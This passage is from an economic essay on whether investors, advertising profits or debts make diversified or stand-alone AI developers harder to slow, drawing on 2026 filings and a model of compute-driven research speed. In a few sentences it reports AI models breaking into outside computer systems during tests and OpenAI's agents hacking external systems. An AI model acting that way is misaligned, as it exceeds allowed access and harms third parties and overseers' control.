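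Schnure's figures make it very unlikely that most of these companies had run out of cash. They do less to explain why the non-oil units cut investment more than their competitors did. Head offices may have given those units less money after a bad year, even though they could still have funded them. That would fit Jensen's account of managers better than Lamont's explanation that outside finance costs more than internal cash. Later research on a much larger sample of diversified companies also found that investment in their smallest divisions moved with the cash flow of the other divisions. The pattern is therefore probably not limited to oil companies, but it is unclear how strong it is in companies as rich as Alphabet.

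### Spending to protect what they have

Economists have long disagreed about whether having a profitable business makes a company more or less eager to develop technology that might replace that business. Suppose a search company makes a profit of $10 billion a year and has no serious competitor. If it develops a new AI product, its annual profit rises to $12 billion. If an outsider develops the product instead, the outsider earns $5 billion a year and the search company's profit falls to $4 billion.

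Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an established company has less to gain from developing a new product than an outsider does. If nobody else is going to develop the product, the search company gains only $2 billion from doing so, because $10 billion of the $12 billion replaces profit it already had. The outsider would gain $5 billion.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 by supposing that the outsider will go ahead if the established company doesn't. The search company must then choose between $12 billion and $4 billion. It would pay up to $8 billion a year to get there first, while the outsider would still pay only $5 billion. In general, the established company will pay more whenever

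profit without a competitor > its profit with a competitor + the competitor's profit.

In the example, 12 is greater than 4 + 5. The condition usually holds because two companies competing for the same customers push prices down.

Both effects are visible at Google. AI Mode, its conversational form of search, earns less than ordinary search. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company gave this as one reason for slower revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. AI Mode is replacing some of the higher revenue Google already earned from ordinary search, as Arrow would have expected. Google has gone ahead anyway, which makes sense if its users would otherwise take their questions to ChatGPT.

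Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has described his reasoning in similar terms. In July 2024 Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, suggested that the industry might soon have built too much and asked what return Alphabet expected. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as Sherwood News reported. He added that not investing to be in front "has a much more significant downside", according to the NZ Herald.

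A company with a large business to protect can have good reason to spend on AI even if the threat to that business is fairly unlikely. Suppose a search company is deciding whether to spend $50 billion on data centres. If it holds back and AI transforms search, it loses $500 billion of future profits. If it builds and AI doesn't transform search, it has wasted the $50 billion. Building is the better bet as long as the chance that AI transforms search is above about 9%. If the company had only $100 billion of profits to protect, the chance would have to be above about 33%.

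Alphabet's quarterly capital expenditure was $13 billion when Pichai made his remark and has roughly quadrupled since. In February 2026 the company planned to spend $175–185 billion that year, which worried investors (Gerut, 2026). By October it had raised the plan to $195–205 billion. In May the biggest technology companies were arguing that they had to keep spending to stay ahead, even as their cash flows eroded (Axios, *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing*, 2026). In July Pichai told investors that AI was "redefining what's possible across every part of our business" (*Q2 2026 earnings call*), which is a case for AI spending that doesn't depend on selling AI.

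In October Alphabet missed analysts' forecasts for both revenue and profit for the first time in nearly four years, and its shares fell by more than 10%. It kept its spending plan for 2026 and still expected a large increase in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported results, raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan and said, "We expect to continue investing aggressively." Executives have an interest in defending money they have already spent, so I give more weight to their plans than to their explanations, although the two have matched for more than two years.

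Gilbert and Newbery's result rests on strong assumptions. In their model, whoever spends enough is certain to succeed. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that when success is certain, even a tiny lead lets one company deter its rivals completely, which hasn't happened in AI. Jennifer Reinganum made success uncertain in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*. She found that if the winner takes most of the market, the established company invests less than its challenger, because it keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds and so has less reason to hurry.

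Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed nobody could sell a patent. If patents are for sale, the more efficient developer always wins the patent race, and an established company that wants the invention can buy it. A search company could likewise license a rival's model instead of trying to outspend the rival. Microsoft did something like this when it invested in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products.

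Even if Gilbert and Newbery are right, the established company's extra motive is defensive. In the example, the search company would pay $8 billion a year if the outsider was going ahead but only $2 billion if it wasn't. This suggests that profits worth protecting make a diversified developer very reluctant to slow down alone. It might be much less reluctant to accept a common rule that also stopped its challengers.

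### If advertising falls

The main objection to the whole argument also relies on Lamont's study. If AI spending depends on advertising profits, a fall in advertising should cut AI spending even when AI itself is doing well. The diversified developer in the earlier example gets $140 billion of its cash flow from other businesses. If a recession reduced that by 20%, the developer would lose $28 billion, nearly three times what it lost when AI's contribution halved. A stand-alone developer with no advertising business wouldn't have this loss.

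An opinion piece carried by Newsio (2025) called advertising both the fuel of the AI boom and an existential risk. *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) has since described growing pressure on the business that "funds everything else Alphabet does". Advertising and AI could also falter at the same time. According to Parameter, Pichai told the BBC that no company would be "immune" if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. The same article put big technology companies' spending on capital expenditure, share buybacks and dividends at 95% of operating cash flow, up from 80% in 2019. They could cut buybacks and dividends before AI spending, but they have less slack than in 2019.

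This reply is good, but it depends on Lamont's result. If Schnure was right, large companies can use savings and borrowing to keep investing through a bad year, and a slump in advertising might barely reduce AI spending. In that case, advertising profits aren't doing much to sustain AI spending either, and these companies will slow down when they stop believing that AI will be profitable.

The comparison with oil is also imperfect because AI might protect Google's search engine, whereas Lamont chose businesses that had nothing to do with oil. An office equipment maker couldn't protect Exxon from a fall in the oil price. Any fall in advertising would leave Alphabet with less money, but if the cause was users moving to chatbots rather than a recession, Alphabet would also have a much stronger reason to spend that money on AI. A mild version of this happened in the autumn of 2026, when growth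 in search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third and Alphabet still planned to spend far more in 2027. But search revenue was still growing, so nobody yet knows what Alphabet would do if that revenue shrank.

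## The case that stand-alone developers are harder to stop

If Alphabet stopped training new models for a year, it would still have income from search, YouTube and its cloud business. Anthropic and OpenAI would have only the models they had already built, which lose value quickly. Schneier and Sanders point out in their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that newer models overtake a frontier model within months, and that open-source and Chinese developers, only a few months behind, give similar models away. A stand-alone developer that paused for a year while others continued would soon be charging for something its customers could get free.

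Anthropic says much the same to investors in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged there that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this.

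The third quarter of 2026 was a mild test of what happens when a stand-alone developer falls behind. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, which implies that second-quarter revenue was about two and a half times first-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's, though customers also disliked its data-retention rules and summer may be a slow season. So a few months of weaker models hurt Anthropic's growth but did not cause a crisis.

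### When creditors bear the losses

Michael Jensen's theory of free cash flow explains why rich companies overspend, but he had earlier described a different problem in companies with heavy debts. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), he and William Meckling argued that the owners of such companies gain from gambles that are bad for the company as a whole. The owners keep everything left after repaying the debt if a gamble works, but they can lose no more than their shares if it fails, and the creditors bear the rest of the loss.

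Suppose Beacon, the invented company whose only business is AI, must repay $100 million in a year. If it improves its models carefully, it will be worth $110 million before repaying the debt. If it rushes out a much larger model instead, it has a 30% chance of being worth $200 million and a 70% chance of being worth $40 million.

| $ million | Careful | Rushed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the company | 110 | 88 |
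| Creditors receive | 100 | 58 |
| Owners receive | 10 | 30 |

Rushing destroys $22 million of value on average, but it triples what the owners can expect to receive. Now suppose that Lantern, with its advertising profits, owned Beacon and had guaranteed the debt. If the rushed model failed, Lantern would have to pay the creditors the missing $60 million, so it would lose $12 million on average by rushing and would prefer to be careful. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that outside profits make a developer easier to slow down.

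Creditors can foresee the problem, and they charge more interest or forbid certain risks. Jensen and Meckling thought owners would pay for the temptation through worse loan terms. The temptation also disappears if a company has enough to lose. With another $200 million in the bank, Beacon's owners would receive $210 million by being careful and $188 million on average by rushing.

*We Should Slow Down*, an AI researcher's blog post from August 2026, applies a version of this argument to "the two companies behind this technology". The researcher writes that market competition and the need to pay off debts and justify valuations drive both companies, and that only government can slow them down, but gives no figures. At Anthropic, at least, ordinary debt was not the main pressure. By Mowshowitz's account, the company had $131 billion on hand, and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first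 half of 2026. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, mostly because its rising share price increased the recorded cost of notes that convert into shares.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power, which total roughly $800 billion, are more like the debts in the theory. Mills reports that some require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their own use fairly quickly. Mills also reports that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. Some of the losses would fall on other companies. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, one financing vehicle bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic, and carries about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by the chipmaker Broadcom. Other commitments are less binding. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $37.5 billion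 from December 2026, but either side can cancel with ninety days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is firm.

For now, then, Anthropic's owners have far too much to lose to resemble Beacon's. That could change if AI sales collapsed, because the shares would lose most of their value while the minimum payments stayed the same. The owners' best option might then be a desperate attempt at a better model.

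### Damages too large to pay

Courts can discourage a company from taking risks by making it pay for the harm it causes, but it can't pay more than it has. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay the damages a court might award.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and $4 billion of extra safety work would remove the danger. The work is clearly worthwhile, because the expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A company worth $2 trillion would do it for purely selfish reasons. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion and it saves money by skipping the work. In general, a company that would have to pay for all the harm it could afford will take the precaution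 if

chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's value > cost of the precaution.

In this example, the company must be worth more than $400 billion. Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion in November, would meet that threshold, though a small stand-alone developer would not. The shares would crash after a disaster, so victims might never collect close to $1.5 trillion, but the owners would still have lost the money. A high valuation therefore gives a stand-alone developer something to protect, much as search does for Alphabet.

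The difference between the two kinds of developer matters much less for the worst harms. If the possible harm were $50 trillion, precautions costing up to $500 billion would be worthwhile, but owners of a $1.5 trillion company would pay at most $15 billion for them, and owners of a $4 trillion company at most $40 billion. A diversified company can also keep its riskiest work in a subsidiary, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's damages.

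Shavell noted that companies with few assets also have little reason to insure themselves, because much of the benefit would go to their victims. Governments often respond by making insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers, but that may not work for AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, or "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover.

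### What buyers of Anthropic's shares paid for

Anthropic and OpenAI each submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, but only Anthropic has gone ahead with a public share sale. On 18 November, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, with trading due to begin on the Nasdaq the next day and the sale due to close on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). About 956 million of these are new shares sold by the company itself, which brings in $79.4 billion before fees. The price was above the range Anthropic had proposed (Oreskovic, 2026).

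A company never has to repay shareholders as it does lenders, but they still put pressure on it because they paid for growth. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, which amounts to about $7.4 billion of profit a year. Its $1.5 trillion valuation is roughly 200 times that. If investors will eventually pay 20 times profit, a more ordinary multiple for a large company, profit has to grow tenfold to support the current price.

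A pause would probably send the shares down sharply, but rough figures suggest that Anthropic could survive one lasting a year. A long pause that its competitors didn't join could ruin it. With the proceeds of the sale, Anthropic has about $210 billion in cash. If its $800 billion of commitments fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe $80 billion a year against annual revenue of $67 billion at the third-quarter rate. Leaving aside salaries and other costs, its cash would cover that gap for the full ten years. If revenue halved, the cash would last about four and a half years, or about 20 months if the commitments also fell due over five years instead of ten.

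Unhappy shareholders couldn't easily replace Anthropic's managers. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic chooses most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose and the people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

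In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published a policy that committed it to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with goals on which it would grade itself, according to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The post is hostile to the company, but the change is important and discouraging. Anthropic made it nine months before selling any shares to the public, so public shareholders can't have caused it, though competition and private investors might have.

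The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The disclosure shows that a stand-alone developer can delay training for a month without disaster. But Anthropic was partly protecting its own property, and Radar Digital notes that the company didn't say whether the delay had changed any release date.

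Anthropic too stopped some work for safety reasons, after four of its models got into outsiders' computer systems during security tests because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company suspended some of those tests and temporarily shut down the training exercises it considered riskiest. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't limit its overall pace unless the rest of the industry does.

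Anthropic's warnings to investors were much broader. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of them, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might improve faster than its safeguards. Lawyers have good reason to list such dangers, because investors can sue over risks a company left out. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would stop, though they make it hard for its managers to say later that they hadn't known.

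### If investors walk away

Schneier, who writes on computer security, and Sanders think AI companies' need to satisfy investors is the root of the problem. Developers who feared what Google and Meta would do with AI founded OpenAI and later Anthropic, but Schneier and Sanders say both companies then gave in to the same market incentives. They doubt that either company will ever make a lasting profit, and they want the US government to take over both if financial markets reach the same conclusion.

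Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models. Local or regional public owners would run the computing centres like water or electricity utilities, with strict rules on what they could charge. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and researchers would have to accept civil-service pay or leave. The public owners could decide how much training to do by comparing its cost with its benefit to the public. Today the companies carry out competing training runs, which Schneier and Sanders think are partly meant to excite investors.

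The plan to nationalise two companies would remove the mechanism that makes stand-alone developers hard to stop, because a public laboratory doesn't go bankrupt when it pauses. Slowing AI down was not the plan's main purpose, and it has two weaknesses as a way of doing so. First, Alphabet, Meta and the Chinese developers would be free to continue, perhaps with the researchers who had refused a pay cut. Second, a government might not want to slow down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in September 2026 President Trump had the leading US developers sign a one-page accord on AI safety whose terms amounted to pressing ahead and policing themselves.

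The condition for a takeover hasn't arisen either. Schneier and Sanders wrote when SpaceX's shares had just slumped and investors doubted AI. Three months later, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first asked.

### Why the companies called for slower progress

Leaders of stand-alone developers have asked to slow down, which is odd if their companies can't afford to. Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises its steps, which run from outside evaluators to an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk then backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). None of the three runs a company with advertising profits like Alphabet's or Meta's.

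A cynic would explain this by saying that companies short of money want a rule to hold back richer rivals whose spending they can't match. Anthropic has already faced similar criticism. 杨's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused its leaders of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the company. But the competitors Sacks worried about make cheap open-source models and are generally poorer than Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports another charge, "doom marketing", that Anthropic advertises its products by calling them dangerous.

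Anthropic's timing looks bad. It first suggested a coordinated slowdown in June, days after its confidential filing. On the same day, its president, Daniela Amodei, said that public markets suited a business as capital-intensive as training AI. In September, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

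But Anthropic wasn't short of money in September. It had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised, and investors were eager to provide more. It also isn't obvious that a common rule would have hurt its richer rivals most. Google was training a larger model that summer to catch up, so a rule that froze everyone would have kept Google behind, while a rule that capped only the most capable models would have let it close the gap. In a long freeze, Alphabet could rely on advertising revenue while Anthropic kept paying for computing power it had ordered because it expected to grow fast.

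Anthropic has a commercial reason to want every AI developer to be careful. It told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would harm its business. Alphabet would suffer too, but Anthropic sells only AI. A stand-alone developer may therefore gain more than a diversified one from a rule that applies to all developers, even though slowing down alone is harder for it.

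OpenAI's decision to delay going public is better evidence than a speech, because waiting could have hurt the company. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing what safety and alignment would require, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). Later that month, he said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests that he thinks public shareholders could make such decisions harder, which supports the case that investors push stand-alone developers forward.

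OpenAI seems to have given up little by delaying its share sale. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in the spring. Anthropic raised more than twice as much from the public, so OpenAI may have forgone some cash, but it was not short of it. SpaceX's slump had also given OpenAI a commercial reason to wait. Delaying a share sale also doesn't delay the development of a model. On the day its fundraising plans emerged, OpenAI launched a set of products designed to let its AI work more independently, and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents began hacking outside systems.

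Anthropic has suffered greater consequences for standing by a different principle. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is still fighting the label in court. The dispute makes it harder to believe that the company's leaders only take profitable positions, but it doesn't show that they would give up a lead over OpenAI or Google.

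Both companies asked for limits on everyone's pace of development but gave up little on their own. A cynical company would do that, but so would a sincere one that expected to be overtaken if it slowed down alone. The closest either came to a real sacrifice was OpenAI's pause in training in July, though after the hacking incident it may have felt it had little choice.

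## The case that investors hold the brake, and how far a funding cut would slow AI

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta became more dependent on investors in 2026, when their capital expenditure rose above the cash from their operations. To keep to their plans, they now have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and investors can refuse to buy their bonds or shares.

Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that the pace of AI construction depends partly on whether bond investors keep buying new debt. He manages corporate bonds at the investment company Invesco, which may own some of the debt he discusses, and he is holding money back in the hope of better terms, so he has reasons to stress lenders' power. But he also expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If he is right, investors will have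 most of their influence over the next two years and much less after that.

### How the companies filled the gap in 2026

Alphabet sold $84.8 billion of shares in June, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut. *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) called it the largest stock offering ever. Technology companies together raised more by selling bonds. By Brill's figures, Amazon issued about $99 billion in bonds in 2026, Alphabet about $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, while Microsoft issued none.

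Hyperscalers' earnings have grown by almost as much as their debt. Brill puts the rise in their debt since the end of 2024 at $365 billion, and the rise in their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation at $323 billion. If the earnings figure is annual, about fourteen months of the extra earnings would repay all the extra debt. In practice, the companies borrow because they are spending those earnings on data centres.

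Bond totals also leave out a lot of the financing. Suppose Lantern, the invented search company, wants a $100 million data centre. It can have a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrow the money, build the centre and lease it to Lantern. Lantern's free cash flow then looks healthier than if it had paid for the building itself, but Lantern has promised years of rent, which the vehicle's lenders are relying on. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports Federal Reserve figures of more than $1 trillion for leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion for guarantees and contract commitments. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total exposure, including ordinary debt, at just over $4 trillion. Much of this falls due over many years, so it isn't comparable with a loan of the same size.

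Such commitments make the companies more dependent on outside money, but they also weaken investors' ability to slow AI development. Investors who refuse to finance the next data centre still can't cancel a lease that Alphabet signed last year.

When money got tighter, the companies also chose to cut share buybacks before data centres. Rijo found that Alphabet bought back no stock in the third quarter. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 and has now gone four quarters without any, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026).

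### What followed the October results

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after it reported quarterly results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates made during the day put the loss in market value at $480 billion to $511 billion, more than twice Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

It is hard to say how much of the fall was about spending. MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) emphasized the missed forecasts and investors' fear that AI was hurting the search business. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Gerut, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for using shareholders' money to build, and called this "a 'how do we pay for it' problem". Alphabet's July results make his reading more plausible, because the company raised its spending plan and its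 shares fell 7% (李, *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估*, 2026).

Meta is a clearer case, because its shares fell 7% even though its revenue and adjusted earnings beat forecasts (Phillips). Amazon's shares also fell, despite strong growth in its cloud business (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

None of the three cut its plans in response. Alphabet kept its 2026 plan, which requires it to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 23% more than in the third. Meta raised the low end of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion. Amazon's current plan is $20 billion higher than the one it began the year with. The closest any of them came to hesitating was when Meta put off giving a figure for 2027, but companies have plenty of other reasons to do that.

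A fall in the share price does little to slow a company like Alphabet because it barely changes the cost of raising money. Alphabet was worth roughly $4 trillion before the October results and $3.5 trillion after them. To raise another $85 billion, it would have had to sell new shares equal to 2.1% of its value before the fall and 2.4% after it. Higher interest rates wouldn't hurt much either. Brill says investors charge financially strong companies a little under 0.8 percentage points more than they charge the US government. If that premium doubled, Alphabet would eventually pay about $0.6 billion a year more on $80 billion of bonds, compared with the roughly $180 billion a year its operations bring in. To force such a company to change course, investors would have to refuse to lend at anything close to current rates.

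For now, lenders are only becoming choosier. Brill says they increasingly want faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, and stronger protection in the leases. They have also demanded a higher premium from Oracle because its borrowing worried them.

Companies that only rent out AI chips have less room to absorb a funding cut. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of these companies' capital spending up to 2030 by almost 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to 蕃新聞's *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (2026). It cut its forecast by 11% for Microsoft and only 2% for Amazon. These are analysts' forecasts, not company decisions, and trouble with construction and permits explains part of the change. Still, we would expect this pattern if profits from other businesses protect a company from nervous lenders. Investors seem most able to slow the companies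 with the least money of their own, so a funding cut could leave the diversified developers further ahead.

### Mark Zuckerberg's votes

Meta has taken the threat from investors seriously. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) describes a filing in which a committee of Meta's directors explains why the company wanted its new class of shares. Managers had told the board in May that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as the autumn. The committee wrote that it was important to secure money "before competitors saturate various funding options", and named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies drawing on the same investors. It added that Meta had enough money for its current needs.

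This is the best evidence that investors matter, because Meta had little to gain by telling them it would need so much of their money. But the solution it chose, new Class C shares with no votes, gives them very little say. Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but holds about 60.6% of the votes, since most of his shares carry ten votes each. He told the committee that he wouldn't support any large share sale that reduced his voting power, even though, by the filing's estimate, Meta could have sold about $700 billion of shares before he lost his majority. The two sides negotiated for eight months, and at one point the committee discussed resigning.

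AI spending wasn't the only reason for the change. The new shares would also let Zuckerberg sell part of his stake without giving up votes, perhaps to pay a proposed California wealth tax. Meta could also use them to buy companies and recruit AI researchers (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). Some shareholders have sued to block the plan (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

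If the plan goes ahead in January 2027, a buyer of Class C shares will be able to sell them or decline to buy more, but won't be able to vote for directors who would spend less.

### Spending only what operations earn

If investors refused, and Alphabet could neither borrow nor sell shares, it could still spend the cash from its operations. That was about $180 billion over the twelve months to September, and it grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it would be a little over $200 billion in 2027. Alphabet could then spend about as much in 2027 as it plans to spend in 2026, but about a third less than the $300 billion now expected. Its existing cash and its stakes in other companies would let it spend more for a while.

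So even if investors refused to provide any more money, Alphabet's spending would probably only stop growing. The refusal would do much more harm to a stand-alone developer that still needed outside money to pay for the computing power it already rented. In both cases, having less money would slow AI only by reducing the computing power available for research, and it could affect the speed of development much less than it affected spending.

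### From computing power to speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a formula for the effect. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between two milestones. At the first, AI automates machine-learning engineering. At the second, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that

- a developer going at full speed takes 18 months to get from one to the other
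- it uses half of its computing power for research
- its total computing power doubles every six months
- the speed of research depends on the square root of the computing power behind it, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast.

The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents these numbers as inputs to an illustration, not as estimates.

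Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so its square root doubles. Research that starts at a speed of 1 reaches a speed of 2 after a year and 2.8 after 18 months. The total work done by then is the area under that curve:

(12 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 31.7.

One unit of work is what the developer's starting computing power can do in a month. Reaching the second milestone takes 31.7 units, however the developer spreads them out.

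Now suppose the developer halves the share of computing power it gives to research. Its research is slower at every moment by a factor of √2, and the arrival time T satisfies

2^(T/12) = 1 + √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 3.59,

which gives T = 22.1 months. Halving research costs only about four months because the developer's total computing power is still doubling every six, so it soon has as many research chips as it started with.

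Stopping that growth causes a much longer delay. Gan's paper doesn't calculate this case, but the result follows from the formula. If total computing power stops growing at the start, the developer does one unit of work a month and needs 31.7 months to finish.

The totals of 18.0 and 22.1 months in the table below are Gan's results, and the others are new calculations with the same model. The last column shows how long the developer spends on the second half of the capability range, where Gan places three-quarters of the danger.

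| What changes | Months between milestones | Months in the second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Research's share of computing power halves | 22.1 | 3.3 |
| Spending stops growing at the start | 21.4 | 4.2 |
| Computing power stops growing after 12 months | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Computing power stops growing after 6 months | 23.3 | 5.4 |
| Computing power stops growing at the start | 31.7 | 7.6 |
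| The same, and research's share also halves | 44.8 | 10.8 |

The third row is closest to what would happen if Alphabet had to rely on its own cash. A company that holds its spending constant still buys new chips every month. In the model, its stock of computing power continues to grow, although no longer exponentially, and reaches the same size less than three and a half months late. Better chips would shorten the delay. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year, which would bring the total time down to just under 21 months. The 31.7 months in the sixth row would require a company to buy only enough chips to replace old ones, and investors are nowhere near forcing Alphabet or Amazon to do that.

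The delay also depends heavily on how soon the developer's computing power stops growing. A developer that has already ordered chips will keep receiving them for some time after its funding ends. If those chips keep its computing power growing for another year, the funding cut delays the second milestone by only about five weeks.

### How far to trust the formula

Gan's growth rate fits recent experience. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It also expects growth at the leading developers to slow within a few years even if funding continues, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep growing faster than the chip industry forever. So if people later blame investors for a slowdown, part of it might have happened anyway.

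The square-root assumption is much less certain, and the results depend heavily on it. If research speed were proportional to computing power and the other assumptions were unchanged, the developer would need 61 months if its computing power stopped growing at the start. If speed depended on the fourth root, so that sixteen times as many chips only doubled it, the developer would need 24 months. Halving research's share matters less, giving 23.4 months if speed is proportional to computing power and 20.6 if it depends on the fourth root.

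The right exponent depends on what limits research. If progress comes mostly from ideas that researchers can test with little computing power, extra chips don't help much and a funding cut does little to slow it. If progress comes from large training runs and thousands of experiments, chips matter more. Automating AI research could raise the exponent, because the AI systems doing the research would need chips too. A company with half as many chips could then run fewer experiments and would have fewer researchers to design them.

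Gan's model already allows for AI speeding up research. For the same computing power, research at the second milestone is ten times as fast as at the first. This figure has no effect on the arrival time after a cut, because the speed-up depends only on how capable the AI is. A delayed developer gets the same help at each stage, just later. If the figure were a hundred, more of the progress would come in the final months, but the totals in the table would stay the same.

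Ideas from outside the company keep arriving even after its computing power stops growing. Suppose published research doubles the value of every chip each year, on top of the growth in Gan's model, and development at full speed still takes 18 months. A developer whose computing power stopped growing at the start would then need about 28 months instead of 31.7. That is still a long delay, about 10 months, so the basic result doesn't depend on assuming each company works alone.

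### Whether research or customers would lose chips first

Gan's assumption that half of computing power goes to research is probably a little low for OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, and MBI Deep Dives put its planned spending on training at $32 billion. If the two figures cover the same machines, training accounts for 64% of the spending. The assumption is probably too high for Google, which says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to Google Cloud, including business customers' use of its Gemini models. Its frontier researchers share the other half with search, advertising and YouTube.

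A developer with many customers can protect its research by serving them less. Suppose its total computing power stops growing, but it raises research's share from 50% to 75%. In Gan's model it then needs 25.8 months instead of 31.7, so moving chips away from customers undoes more than 40% of the delay. OpenAI would have less scope to do this if research already takes 64%. Google has more scope, and its managers have said that developing AGI comes first when they allocate chips. But Google has signed contracts to supply cloud customers for years, so it couldn't move most of those chips quickly without breaking them.

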